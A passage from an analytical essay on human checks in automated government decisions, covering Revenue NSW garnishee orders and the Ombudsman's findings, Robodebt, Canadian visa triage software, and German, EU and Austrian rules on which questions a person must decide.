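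The 21-day precondition had a similar problem. In an example dated December 2022, the relevant line has a value of 16 days, an approved minimum of 14, and an explanation that a green light means at least 21 days have passed. This may well be correct, because the 14 days probably run from the letter announcing the licence suspension, which goes out after the instruction to the transport agency. Still, the officer has to be satisfied that at least 21 days have passed, and the number on the screen is 16. In 2020, the only 21-day line Emmett and Pulsford could find was labelled "Period for Issue after EN", and they couldn't tell whether it was the line for this precondition. The later explanations show that it wasn't, because an EN is an examination notice, which demands information from the debtor.

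### A tick box for a state of mind

Revenue NSW revised the report twice in response to legal advice. In May 2021, after reading Emmett's opinion, it added a sentence in which the officer "confirms the condition precedent" has been met, without explaining what the condition was. It also added five lights about alternatives to a garnishee order, but these were a rather poor substitute for considering the alternatives. The light for property seizure, for example, was green unless a seizure order had resolved one of the person's debts in the past six months, so it was always green for someone whose property the state had never tried to seize.

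The changes of March 2022 followed advice from the Crown Solicitor's Office, the state government's own lawyers, and they were better. Each light now had an explanation in words. The officer also had to tick a box beside three statements, which in short were:

- I have read the report and understand that it is open to me to issue these orders.
- I am not bound to follow the green lights, and may choose property seizure or a charge on land.
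- I am satisfied that the Act authorises enforcement against each person listed, because the fines are still unpaid after at least 21 days and there is no record of a problem with service.

The spreadsheet records the officer's own state of mind as one more red or green cell, which turns green when the officer ticks the box.

An officer who read these statements at least knew what they were deciding, which someone looking at the 2019 version might not have known. But the officer had no more evidence about any debtor than before, and the grounds for being satisfied were still the outputs of the software that had proposed the orders.

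### What the lawyers agreed on, and what they didn't

Emmett gave the Ombudsman two more opinions, and the last, in May 2023, concluded that the process was still unlawful. Revenue NSW suspended the system and asked the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, for advice. That August, Sexton and Zelie Heger advised that the version in use since May 2022 complied with the Act.

According to the NSW Ombudsman's summary, the two sides agreed that nothing in the Act forbids using software to prepare these decisions. They also agreed that an officer may approve orders in batches, because the officer's task is narrow, debtors have no right to advance notice, and people can be grouped if their situations are the same in every respect relevant under the Act. But both sides accepted that the officer has to think, and that approving a batch simply because the lights are green is unlawful.

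They disagreed about what the officer has to think about:

| Question | Emmett | Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|
| If section 71 is met, can the officer still choose to do nothing? | Probably yes, though with "real doubt" | No, apart from the Act's separate hardship provisions |
| Must the officer consider seizing property or charging land instead? | Yes | No |
| Can the officer leave the individual files unread? | Only after considering what kind of information they hold and reasonably concluding that it would not change the decision | Yes, without that extra step |
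| Is the 2022 version of the process lawful? | No | Yes |

The first row concerns residual discretion, meaning a freedom not to act even when the Act says action "is to be taken". Emmett originally accepted that action was mandatory, but changed his mind after a 2021 court decision about similar words in another statute. Both sides admitted there were reasonable arguments either way, and no court has ruled on the question.

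How much the officer has to check depends on how one reads the phrase "is to be taken". If the officer only has to be satisfied that section 71 applies, one page and a tick box might be enough. If the officer also has to decide whether to act, and how, the page leaves out most of what a sensible person would want to know, such as whether the debtor has a car worth seizing or three children to feed.

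The Solicitor General also argued that officers have to make so many of these decisions that parliament is unlikely to have wanted them to investigate each debtor's property. The NSW Ombudsman accepted the Solicitor General's conclusions for the purposes of the investigation but objected to this argument, and the objection seems right. The volume is high because Revenue NSW automated the process, and an agency shouldn't be able to reduce its legal duties by automating its work. When parliament debated the Act in 1996, nobody seems to have mentioned garnishee orders. The Solicitor General himself saw a risk that a court would call it "artificial" to suggest that a person can think about thousands of debtors at once.

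In the Solicitor General's view, a ticked box is initial evidence that the officer read and understood the report, and anyone who challenges the order has to prove otherwise. A debtor whose card has just been declined would probably struggle to do that. Even winning wouldn't achieve much, since the debt would remain and Revenue NSW could still collect it. The Ombudsman considers a court challenge quite unlikely for this reason.

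### The findings

The Ombudsman reached a different finding for each version of the process. The findings also cover other debts to the state, such as ambulance bills. Revenue NSW collected these debts with the same system for two years under a separate Act.

| Debts | Period | What a person did | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | January 2016 to March 2019 | Nothing at the point of decision | Contrary to law |
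| Fines | March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved batches on the traffic lights | Wrong, but not found unlawful |
| Fines | Since March 2022 | Also ticked the three statements | No adverse finding |
| Other state debts | March 2018 to March 2019 | Nothing at the point of decision | Contrary to law |
| Other state debts | March 2019 to March 2020 | Approved batches on the traffic lights | Wrong, because of an unacceptable risk of illegality |

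The middle period for fines was the hardest to judge. Revenue NSW argued that a poor form doesn't make a decision unlawful, because an officer may have understood the law and thought about the batch anyway. It said its officers were trained and knew what the lights meant. The Ombudsman had no testimony from the officers to contradict this, so it found only that the system was defective, because the system had not given officers a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly recorded what they decided.

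This seems fair on the evidence, but the result is odd, because the lawfulness of three years of approvals may depend on what a few people were thinking at the time, which nobody can now find out. A date of service at least leaves a record that someone else can check later.

Revenue NSW started the system without legal advice. In November 2019 it said that it still had none and didn't need any, because it had added the human check. It first received written advice from the Crown Solicitor in February 2022, six years after the launch. Federal guidance had recommended involving administrative lawyers in such projects since 2007, but there was little guidance for state agencies in 2016, so the NSW Ombudsman made no formal finding against Revenue NSW on this point. He said, however, that an agency that started such a system without legal advice today could be guilty of maladministration for that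 alone.

Two of the recommendations changed the officer's check. Revenue NSW was to state in the report that it excludes anyone who has applied to have a debt written off and is waiting for an answer. It was also to find and record anything that debtors or their representatives had submitted, in writing or by phone, and either handle those cases manually or flag them for the officer to read before approving the batch. The second change is probably more valuable because it gives the officer information that the rules haven't already processed. Other recommendations covered banks that take protected welfare money and telling people how to challenge an order.

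When the report came out on 30 April 2024, the NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all the recommendations, and the finance minister said that work had begun. The announcement said staff now "review" garnishee orders before they go out, and listed this among the improvements already made, but the word overstates their role, which is to approve a summary. Revenue NSW had told the Ombudsman in September 2023 that it meant to restart the system for fines once it had made the Solicitor General's adjustments, and the Ombudsman considered it reasonable to rely on his advice.

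### Robodebt: one question for every debt

The Australian federal government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had a simpler legal flaw. It demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and treated the average as actual earnings unless the person could prove otherwise. Someone who was out of work for six months and then earned a good wage for six would appear to have earned half that wage all year, and so to have claimed benefits dishonestly or by mistake.

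The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not appear to fit the legislation. The government went ahead without changing the law. It largely abandoned the method in November 2019, the same month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

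Checking the cases one at a time would not have stopped the unlawful debts. An officer with a list could have confirmed that each person had received the benefit, that the tax record was theirs, that a letter had gone out and that no reply had come back, and still have approved thousands of these debts. The debts were lawful only if an average could prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and that question needed only one answer for the whole scheme. The lawyers had answered it, but their advice did not stop the scheme.

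### Checking a system once, and checking each case

Authority, scope and preconditions can all raise questions of both kinds. For Revenue NSW, these are questions about the whole system:

- Does "satisfied" require a person?
- May that person approve a batch?
- From which date do the 21 days run, and does the software count from that date?
- Which officers hold a delegation?

These are questions about one debtor:

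- Did this person receive the notice?
- Have they paid since?
- Have they applied for more time, or written in?

Answering a system question takes skilled people and perhaps weeks of work, but the work hardly grows with the number of orders. A few legal opinions cost little when spread over 1.5 million orders a year. If Revenue NSW had asked in 2015 whether section 73 needed a human decision, one answer could have prevented three years of unlawful orders. Its nightly check was a poor place to raise such questions, because an officer with 7,386 names and a file due at the banks won't reconsider what the Fines Act means.

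Legal advice about a system also goes out of date. Revenue NSW made significant changes in August 2016, September 2018, March 2019, May 2021 and March 2022, and any of them could have made earlier advice obsolete. Robodebt showed that someone must also be able to stop the launch if the advice is that the system is unlawful. A rule that no system may start, or restart after a major change, without written legal advice would help more here than adding another tick box.

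Questions about individual debtors are different because the answers can vary from one debtor to the next. Software is much better than a tired officer at checking 7,386 dates against a minimum. A person improves the check only by looking at evidence the software hasn't used, such as a letter, a note of a phone call or proof of where a notice went.

Nobody can do that for every name, but an officer could do it for a sample. If a share p of the orders has a defect that is visible in the file, a random sample of n files will include at least one of them with probability

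1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of orders have a defect and the officer checks 20 files a night, one night's sample has an 18% chance of including a bad file. After twenty nights, or 400 files, the chance is 98%. The officer would still have to recognise the defect, and the check would come too late for people whose money has already gone. But it would expose a faulty rule or bad address data within about a month, while the traffic lights might stay green for years. It might also help to meet Emmett's condition for leaving the other files unread, since the officer would have some evidence about what was in them.

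## Canadian visas: eligibility approved by software, admissibility decided by an officer

Canada's immigration Act also uses the word "satisfied", which made fully automatic orders unlawful in New South Wales. Under a section that the Federal Court (2024) quoted in *Luk v. Canada*, someone becomes a temporary resident "if an officer is satisfied" of several things. But Canada's Parliament amended the Act in 2016 to allow automated decisions, according to the *Red Tape Review Progress Report* (2026) from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department that handles visas. IRCC could therefore probably let software approve visitors without an officer, as it already does for some lighter travel permits. For an ordinary visitor visa, it splits the decision into eligibility and admissibility. Software can approve eligibility in easy cases, and an officer decides admissibility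 and the remaining eligibility cases.

### Two questions, both of them preconditions

Applicants are eligible if they meet the requirements of the programme they applied to. Visitors mainly have to convince an officer that they will leave Canada at the end of their stay, so officers look at their savings, jobs, family at home and reason for the trip. Applicants are admissible if nothing about them bars them from the country. Admissibility checks include security and criminality, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee.

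A visitor must be both eligible and admissible, so both questions are preconditions. The arrangement therefore only partly matches the proposal to keep jurisdictional questions for people, although software weighs the case and an officer confirms that no legal bar exists. Eligibility also usually takes more judgement than admissibility. An officer can look up whether someone has a criminal record, though not always how much it should count, while deciding eligibility can mean guessing whether a young man with modest savings will go home.

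In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for similar tools for work permits, IRCC answered "yes" when asked whether the system would make assessments that require judgement or discretion. The department tries to make this safe by limiting the software to files that an officer would almost certainly approve.

### A routine file and a harder one

IRCC began using these tools in 2018 for online applications from China and India, and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to its briefing note for the immigration minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Suppose a retired teacher in Chengdu, who visited her son in Toronto six years ago, applies to visit him again.

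The software first applies rules that experienced officers wrote, which send complicated files straight to a person. It then applies rules that machine learning produced from old applications. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government files obtained through access-to-information requests, explains that these rules come from a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about the applicant. Each path through the tree ends in a group of past applicants who gave the same answers. If officers approved that group reliably enough, the path can become a rule for approving new applicants. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, but its 2022 briefing gives an example of simple cases. They involve certain people whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years, so the teacher has a good chance.

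If an applicant fits a rule, the software approves her eligibility and passes her file to an officer, who checks her security and criminal background and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the software's approval. IRCC also diverts some of the files that the software selects for approval, and officers review those in full.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes an online post about a man who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours on the way to Japan. He reported having C$1,500 for his time in Canada, but the officer found his assets insufficient and wasn't satisfied that he would leave. The post doesn't show whether software had sorted his application, or how. Visitor applications that the software doesn't approve are grouped by complexity and sent to an officer, who judges both eligibility and admissibility from the whole file.

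Failing to get an automatic approval is not supposed to count against an applicant. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a similar tool for visitor records, which let visitors extend their stay, and says officers still approve most of the applications the tool doesn't.

### How the division varies

Most of the automated programmes listed in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* follow the visitor pattern, including work permit extensions and working-holiday permits. In November 2025 IRCC published an assessment of a tool for study permit extensions too, as Immigration News Canada reported. Other programmes divide the work differently:

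| Programme | What software may approve | What an officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from abroad | The applicant's eligibility | Admissibility, the final decision and all harder files |
| Spouses and partners | The eligibility of both the sponsor and the applicant | Admissibility, the final decision and all harder files |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part only | Everything about the refugee, and harder sponsor files |
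| Canada–Ukraine emergency travel | Eligibility and the final approval for some people; it also records admissibility | All other files, including every refusal |
| Electronic travel authorisations | Eligibility, admissibility and the final approval for some people | All other files, including every refusal |

IRCC's reasons are mostly about saving time. When it extended automation to spouses applying from abroad, it explained in *Advanced analytics to speed up processing* (2024) that approving routine sponsors automatically would free officers for the other sponsors and reunite families sooner.

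The refugee programme comes close to reversing the proposal. Private sponsors in Canada agree to support a refugee, and software can approve a routine sponsor, such as one who has successfully sponsored refugees before, according to IRCC's *Automation to help process privately sponsored refugee applications* (2022). Whether the sponsor qualifies is a precondition that records can often settle. IRCC gives that question to software and leaves the refugee's own case, which is surely harder and more serious, entirely to people. This division seems sensible, but it has little to do with the distinction between jurisdiction and the merits.

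Electronic travel authorisations are for people who don't need a visa but must get permission before they fly to Canada. Software can approve some of these applications completely, including admissibility, so deciding admissibility doesn't seem to inherently require a person. IRCC's general explanation is that it can automate every approval for some kinds of application within its existing case-management system. That doesn't explain why a visitor from India needs an officer's decision when one from France doesn't. Presumably IRCC considers travellers from visa-exempt countries lower risk.

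The Ukraine measure is harder to interpret. IRCC's *Automate the review of non-complex applications for Temporary Resident Visas* lists the "recording of positive admissibility determinations" among the automated steps. The software may have recorded the result of security checks that a person or another system had already done, or it may have determined admissibility itself.

### What officers know about the software's answer

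According to Das and colleagues' summary, IRCC promises in its assessment of the visitor visa tool that officers won't know the tool's rules or receive its analysis. This should make it harder for them to defer to the tool. Still, an officer who has only admissibility left to check can probably work out that the software approved eligibility.

For work permits, IRCC does show officers which group the software put each application in, using a spreadsheet that also lists key facts from the file. IRCC trains officers never to let the grouping replace their own assessment, and the user manual warns that the groups are administrative and not a guide to risk.

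Data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry reviewed the working-holiday tool. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, they warned that officers who know the software approved someone's eligibility may check admissibility less strictly. IRCC replied that it had trained its officers and left the rules out of their manual, and that staff would fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week. The sample is a good answer to the warning, but hiding the rules is a weaker one because the reviewers were worried about officers knowing the result.

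Hiding the rules also makes some errors harder to catch. Suppose the software approved the teacher because of her earlier visit, but that visit was made by someone else with the same name. An officer who doesn't know the visit mattered has no particular reason to check it.

### What IRCC has published about errors

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems like these. This scored questionnaire assigns each system one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. The visitor visa assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it. Das and colleagues count only nine risk questions that invite a long answer.

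The visitor visa and work permit tools are both at level 2 (moderate impact). That level requires a peer review, a plain-language notice and a meaningful explanation for anyone refused. It doesn't require an officer. According to the form, "decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement". People therefore remain involved in these decisions in large part because of IRCC's own policy, which the department can change more easily than Parliament can change the Act. In *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law* (2025), the Canadian Bar Association's immigration lawyers urged IRCC to put provisions on the subject into the Act and its regulations. Some European laws already specify questions that a person must decide.

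In the work permit assessment, IRCC agreed that the stakes of these decisions are very high, but it rated the likely impact on each of people's rights, health and economic interests as "little to no impact". It explained that the tools only sort files and approve eligibility, so they don't cause negative impacts themselves. This is reasonable if software can only do harm by refusing someone.

The peer reviews are favourable but don't establish how accurate the tools are. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visitor visa system in 2018. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that this was before the current federal rules on automated decisions, so the review doesn't cover everything in them. The review also came before IRCC introduced the model for the rest of the world. The reviewers liked the decision tree because people can follow it,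 but recommended trying more complex models too. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The foreign ministry's reviewers worked from documents IRCC supplied, and their published summary calls the working-holiday tool "highly accurate" without giving a figure.

IRCC's 2022 briefing reports that the system makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster. The whole application must speed up by less, because an officer still checks admissibility and makes the decision. If the figure means 87% less time, and eligibility used to take half the time spent on a file, the whole file would take about 44% less time.

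According to the same briefing, officers fully review "a certain percentage" of the software's approvals, but it doesn't give the percentage or how often they disagree. Publishing both figures would take IRCC very little effort, and a modest random sample would be as informative here as for the debt orders in New South Wales. If officers agreed with all of a thousand randomly chosen approvals, we could be 95% confident that they would disagree with fewer than about 0.3% of all approvals.

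Even a very low rate of disagreement would only show that officers agree with software trained on officers' decisions. If both accept a certain kind of bank statement too readily, the review will not reveal it. To find such errors, IRCC would have to compare approvals with records of who left the country.

### What applicants and judges can see

Das and colleagues studied what applicants understand of this system. They collected 3,227 posts, going back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada and used a clustering program to sort them into 42 topics. They closely read the posts in the three topics specifically about visitor visas, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the collection.

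People in these discussions exchange guesses about how much money is enough, whether a US visa speeds things up and whether a family should apply together. One woman wrote that IRCC had refused to let her parents visit. She was now pregnant, due in November, and wanted their help, but worried that a second refusal would count against them later. IRCC considers refusals reversible in its assessment, and her parents could apply again, but they might not be approved before the birth.

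Das and colleagues call this gap an "epistemic asymmetry", because reviewers can interpret the decision tree and applicants cannot. They also find that applicants believe nationality affects their treatment, and that the official assessment gives too little weight to waiting. The study is good evidence that applicants are confused, but much weaker evidence about the software, because the people posting can't tell whether software sorted their file, and those who were approved quickly have little reason to post. Applicants would also be guessing what officers want if IRCC used no software.

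Going to court doesn't reveal much more. In *Luk*, an applicant from Hong Kong who had been refused a permit to study baking and pastry management argued that an "inanimate object" had made the decision. The file identified the officer only as "KL", and he said nothing proved that KL was an authorised officer rather than an assistant "filling in for the computer". This was purely a question of authority, which even Lord Morris in *Anisminic* would have let a court consider. Justice Mandy Aylen answered briefly that she had evidence that an officer had made the decision and given reasons, and no evidence that an algorithm had made it. She added that help from AI would not by itself make a decision unfair, but the case didn't depend on that remark.

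According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), the court in an earlier case, *Haghshenas*, called the use of AI "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision. A later case, *Mehrara*, concerned Chinook, an Excel-based tool that shows officers many applications on one screen. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says the ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about such technology.

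All three cases were about refusals. People don't sue when software approves their eligibility, so judges will seldom examine the decisions of a system that can only approve.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

IRCC's main answer to its critics is that none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. This rules out a serious kind of error, because if the software fails to recognise a good applicant, an officer still reads the file and the mistake only delays the application. An officer also decides every refusal and has to give reasons that a court can examine.

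Wrong approvals remain possible. An officer checking criminal records is unlikely to notice that a letter from an employer is fake. The applicant won't complain, so to catch these errors IRCC depends on its samples and on officers who happen to see something odd and reopen the eligibility decision.

The rule also can't stop the software from affecting the files it leaves to officers. Imagine that 80 of every 100 applicants deserve a visa, and that the software correctly approves the eligibility of 50 of them. Officers then fully assess the other 50, and only 30 of those deserve one. The share they should refuse has risen from 20% to 40% because the software has taken out 50 deserving applicants. Officers may become more suspicious because they see a larger share of bad applications, and any officer who knows how the system works will know that the software didn't approve these people.

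IRCC trains its officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. That may help, but IRCC could also measure whether it still influences their decisions. It already sends some approvable files for full review. If it mixed these in with the other files unmarked, it could compare their refusal rate with the rate for similar applicants before the software was introduced.

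Another complaint is that the benefits of automation go to people who already had an advantage. Someone who has been to Canada before may get through faster, while a first-time traveller with an unusual job waits for an officer. IRCC answers that automation leaves officers more time for complex files. That is plausible, but IRCC also concedes in its note to the minister that complexity will always affect processing times.

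The software may also have learned from biased decisions. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that a parliamentary committee found in 2022 that racial bias was a factor in low approval rates for French-speaking African students, which had fallen as low as 27%. Officers made those decisions on study permits, but a visitor visa model trained on similar decisions might rarely approve people from the same countries. Those applicants would then wait longer, even though the software never refused them. IRCC has lawyers, policy experts and officers review the rules for such problems. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has yet examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes.

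Requiring an officer to make every refusal doesn't ensure that the officer reads the file carefully. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media, cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. Chinook can generate refusal notes for them. Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive that in one case the reasons for refusal had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had really reviewed it.

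IRCC replies that Chinook isn't AI and doesn't recommend decisions, and that officers may not use generative AI to decide applications. But according to New Canadian Media, the *Toronto Star* reported in March 2026 that IRCC had refused a permanent residence applicant after generative AI used in the review made up details of her job duties. An officer would have been responsible for that refusal too.

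## European laws that name the questions a person must decide

Some European laws require a person to decide certain questions, whereas Canada's rule that only people may refuse a visa depends on the outcome. Germany's general rule reserves discretion for people and lets machines apply preconditions, which is close to the reverse of the proposal to give people the jurisdictional questions.

### Germany keeps discretion for people

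Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue fully automatic rulings since 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling explain. The section, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, sets two conditions. A legal provision must permit full automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

An authority has a margin of judgement where courts accept its view of whether a vague precondition is met. In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, Covilla (2024) uses an imaginary rule for fruit sellers to show how this differs from discretion. If the local health authority finds rotten fruit, it must close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. The authority exercises discretion when it chooses among these measures, while deciding whether a bruised peach counts as "rotten"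 is a judgement about a precondition.

Section 35a probably doesn't reserve the question about the peach for a person. Covilla notes that German law recognises a margin of judgement about preconditions only in specific cases, such as marking exams. In other cases, the law assumes that there is one right answer, which a court can check in full, so section 35a doesn't stop a machine from giving it, however much thought it takes. Scholars have criticised this narrow reading. By the same logic, a machine could diagnose the Massachusetts horse with glanders if the law required officials to kill every infected horse and another provision allowed the automation.

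The need for a separate legal provision is therefore very important. One example is *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets public broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically and repeats the ban on discretion and margins of judgement. Whether a household owes a flat fee and has paid it is among the most mechanical questions in public law.

Germany and the proposal use different tests. The German test is whether the law already fixes the answer. If it does, a machine can apply it. If it doesn't, whoever writes the program would be making a choice that the law gave to an official. The proposal's test is what happens when an answer is wrong, and it picks out preconditions because an error there can undo the whole decision. Both tests can be right about the same question. For example, missing a 21-day deadline is a serious legal error, and software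 can count the days very reliably.

The German test can also be hard to apply. The lawyers in New South Wales never agreed on whether the words "is to be taken" left an officer free to do nothing. Under section 35a, the answer would determine whether the state could automate its garnishee orders.

A machine also needs the facts to apply preconditions correctly. When the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state parliament, adopted its own section 35a, it added a requirement that the authority consider any fact a person reports that matters in their case and that the automatic procedure would miss.

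### Tax returns: flags, random draws and a note to the official

Tax offices follow a separate law, the Fiscal Code. Section 155(4) lets them assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Section 88(5) governs the software used to find such reasons, known in the Code as a risk management system.

Suppose a plumber in Mainz claims unusually high travel costs. The system flags that item, and an official has to review it and may ask for a mileage log, but can leave the other entries alone. If the system flags nothing, the assessment can go out without anyone having read the return. The official therefore checks particular sub-questions, though the software picks them for each taxpayer, and they mostly concern facts and amounts.

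A system like this can't reveal what its own rules overlook. The Code therefore requires the tax office to select a sufficient number of returns at random for a full check by officials. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) stresses that officials must not limit these checks to the flagged items. Otherwise, if the plumber's return were selected, the official would only recheck the travel costs and miss the home office the plumber had invented.

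Random draws also make it harder to plan around the checks, because nobody can predict which returns will be drawn. In 2006 Germany's federal auditors criticised "green weeks", periods when tax offices accepted returns practically unchecked. Tax advisers who knew the dates could put less work into returns and charge less for them. The Code now keeps details of the risk system secret where publishing them could endanger fair taxation, but people can still guess its rules by seeing which returns are accepted.

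The published draw sizes are small. Rhineland-Palatinate told its offices to draw 3% of cases, then cut this to 2% from the 2018 tax year. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz gives 2% as the level in the other states. For an office with 10,000 returns, the cut means 200 full checks instead of 300. If one return in 200 contains a kind of error that no rule looks for, the chance of drawing at least one such return falls from about 78% to 63%. A whole state would almost certainly draw some, but someone would have to compare results between offices to see a pattern.

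Taxpayers can also ask for an official to review their case. The return has a field for explaining why this is needed, and under the Code, an entry there is a reason not to decide the case by computer alone. A taxpayer might use it to say that she has deducted a cost based on an interpretation of the law that the tax office may not share.

The note takes little effort and adds information that the software lacks, but it only works if people know about the field and want attention. The plumber who made up a home office will leave the field blank, so the tax office also needs the random draw.

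### Two people to confirm one face

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires people to decide one question, whether a remote biometric identification system has identified the right person. Such a system might compare faces in a railway station with a watch list. Whoever uses it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the match. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

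Identity is a precondition here, because a warrant for one man doesn't allow the police to hold another who looks like him. It is also a factual question that someone can often settle by looking, without reading a file, so it suits a short human check better than many other preconditions do.

The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who knows that the first has said yes may add very little. If each reviewer accepts one false match in five, two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would both accept only one in 25. In practice the gain will be smaller, because both see the same blurry picture and the software has picked a candidate who resembles the person in it.

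The check also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a watch list. Two careful reviewers could correctly identify a woman whom the police should have taken off the list a year ago, so someone else has to ask whether she belongs on it.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In those cases, only the Act's general duty of human oversight remains. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the rule where it would help most.

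The rule won't apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it.

### The SCHUFA ruling: which step is the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises the automation and provides safeguards. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process, so it is important to know which step is the decision.

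The EU's Court of Justice answered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

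The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe her the protection of Article 22, because the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender, which didn't know how the score was produced, couldn't explain it. Covilla reads the ruling as permitting automation even in discretionary decisions, as long as there are safeguards such as transparency and a person who steps in on request.

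Under the ruling, if a bank clerk almost always follows SCHUFA's score, SCHUFA has already made the decision in the legal sense, even if the clerk has full authority to grant the loan and signs every refusal. An officer in Europe who approved thousands of names because the lights were green would probably be in the same position as the clerk. The Court didn't define how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", but a bank could start by counting how often its staff depart from the score.

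Austria's government plans to let chatbots advise people on how to apply to public authorities, and it relies on the SCHUFA ruling to argue that Article 22 doesn't cover this. In its explanatory notes, Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, it reasons that the advice binds neither the applicant nor the authority. This isn't a very convincing use of the ruling, since a credit score doesn't bind a bank either. A person may never apply for a benefit if a chatbot wrongly tells her she can't get it. The government's fallback argument is better: nobody has to use the chatbot, and anyone can end the conversation.

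### Austria lets authorities decide without an official

The same Austrian law also removes the need for an official to approve rulings that an authority automates fully, through a new section 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act. Until now, an official had to approve every written ruling, even one that a machine produced in bulk. *Austria*, a 2026 article on the older law, describes a ruling without that approval as null and void.

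The National Council, the lower house, passed the law on 23 September 2026 with the votes of the three governing parties, according to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). The upper house approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). It takes effect at the end of the day on which the government promulgates it.

Under the bill, Österreichisches Parlament's *Regierungsvorlage*, section 18a leaves it to the highest authority in each field to name by regulation the decisions that software may make. If it hasn't, the authority that handles the cases can name them itself. The decisions must be suitable for automation, given the facts, the legal questions and the state of the technology. The government has in mind mass procedures in which the statute largely fixes the result and officials work from forms and documents.

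Unlike Germany, Austria doesn't exclude discretionary decisions from automation. The government argues in its notes that an authority can settle in advance how it will use its discretion and have software apply those rules. Suppose a law lets a town grant up to €500 towards a bicycle. The town could fix an amount for each income band, and the software would award the amount for the applicant's band. A person has then exercised discretion, but only once for all applicants. An applicant's unusual reason for needing the full €500 counts only if the town anticipated it.

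This depends on an old idea in Austrian law about what makes a ruling the authority's own. In 1987 the Constitutional Court held that it was enough for the authority to have actually brought the ruling about and to be able to exercise a "determining influence" over the automated process, even if the ruling couldn't be traced to a particular person's thinking. A 1980 decision had described two ways to achieve this. The responsible official could approve the printout, or the authority could approve the program and leave the people who ran it no choices. The Fines Act in New South Wales, by contrast, made the power depend on an officer's state of mind.

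Section 18a turns the determining influence into four requirements:

- The authority must be able to trace sufficiently how the system works.
- A competent authority must test the system before use and document the tests.
- The authority must be able to intervene in the process.
- It must keep checking that the rulings are lawful.

With rule-based software, an official's approval of the system may be enough to show determining influence, because the program fixes every result in advance. The government accepts that this doesn't work for machine learning, because people often can't predict its results exactly. Under Österreichisches Parlament's notes, the authority must also understand the training data for such systems, which normally mustn't keep changing their own methods once in use. If the law changes, an official must approve the adapted system again after another test phase.

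The law treats some errors as more serious than others. If no regulation or statute permits automation for that kind of case, or if the official electronic signature is missing, there is no valid ruling. If the authority skipped the test phase, the ruling is unlawful but becomes final unless someone objects in time. The errors that prevent a valid ruling are quick to check for, and whoever sets up the system can check for most of them once. Finding out whether the authority really had a determining influence takes far more work, and an error there affects the ruling less.

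The government also had to define full automation. A ruling counts as fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. It still counts if an official typed in the data or if officials check a sample. The older approval rule still covers a draft that an official examines comprehensively and then confirms. The batch approvals in New South Wales would presumably count as fully automated.

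### A human decision on request

People who receive an automated ruling can object within two weeks without showing that anything is wrong with it. The objection cancels the ruling, and the authority may not fully automate the new one, so an official decides the case. This lets the person with the most to lose, who also knows the facts, choose what to check.

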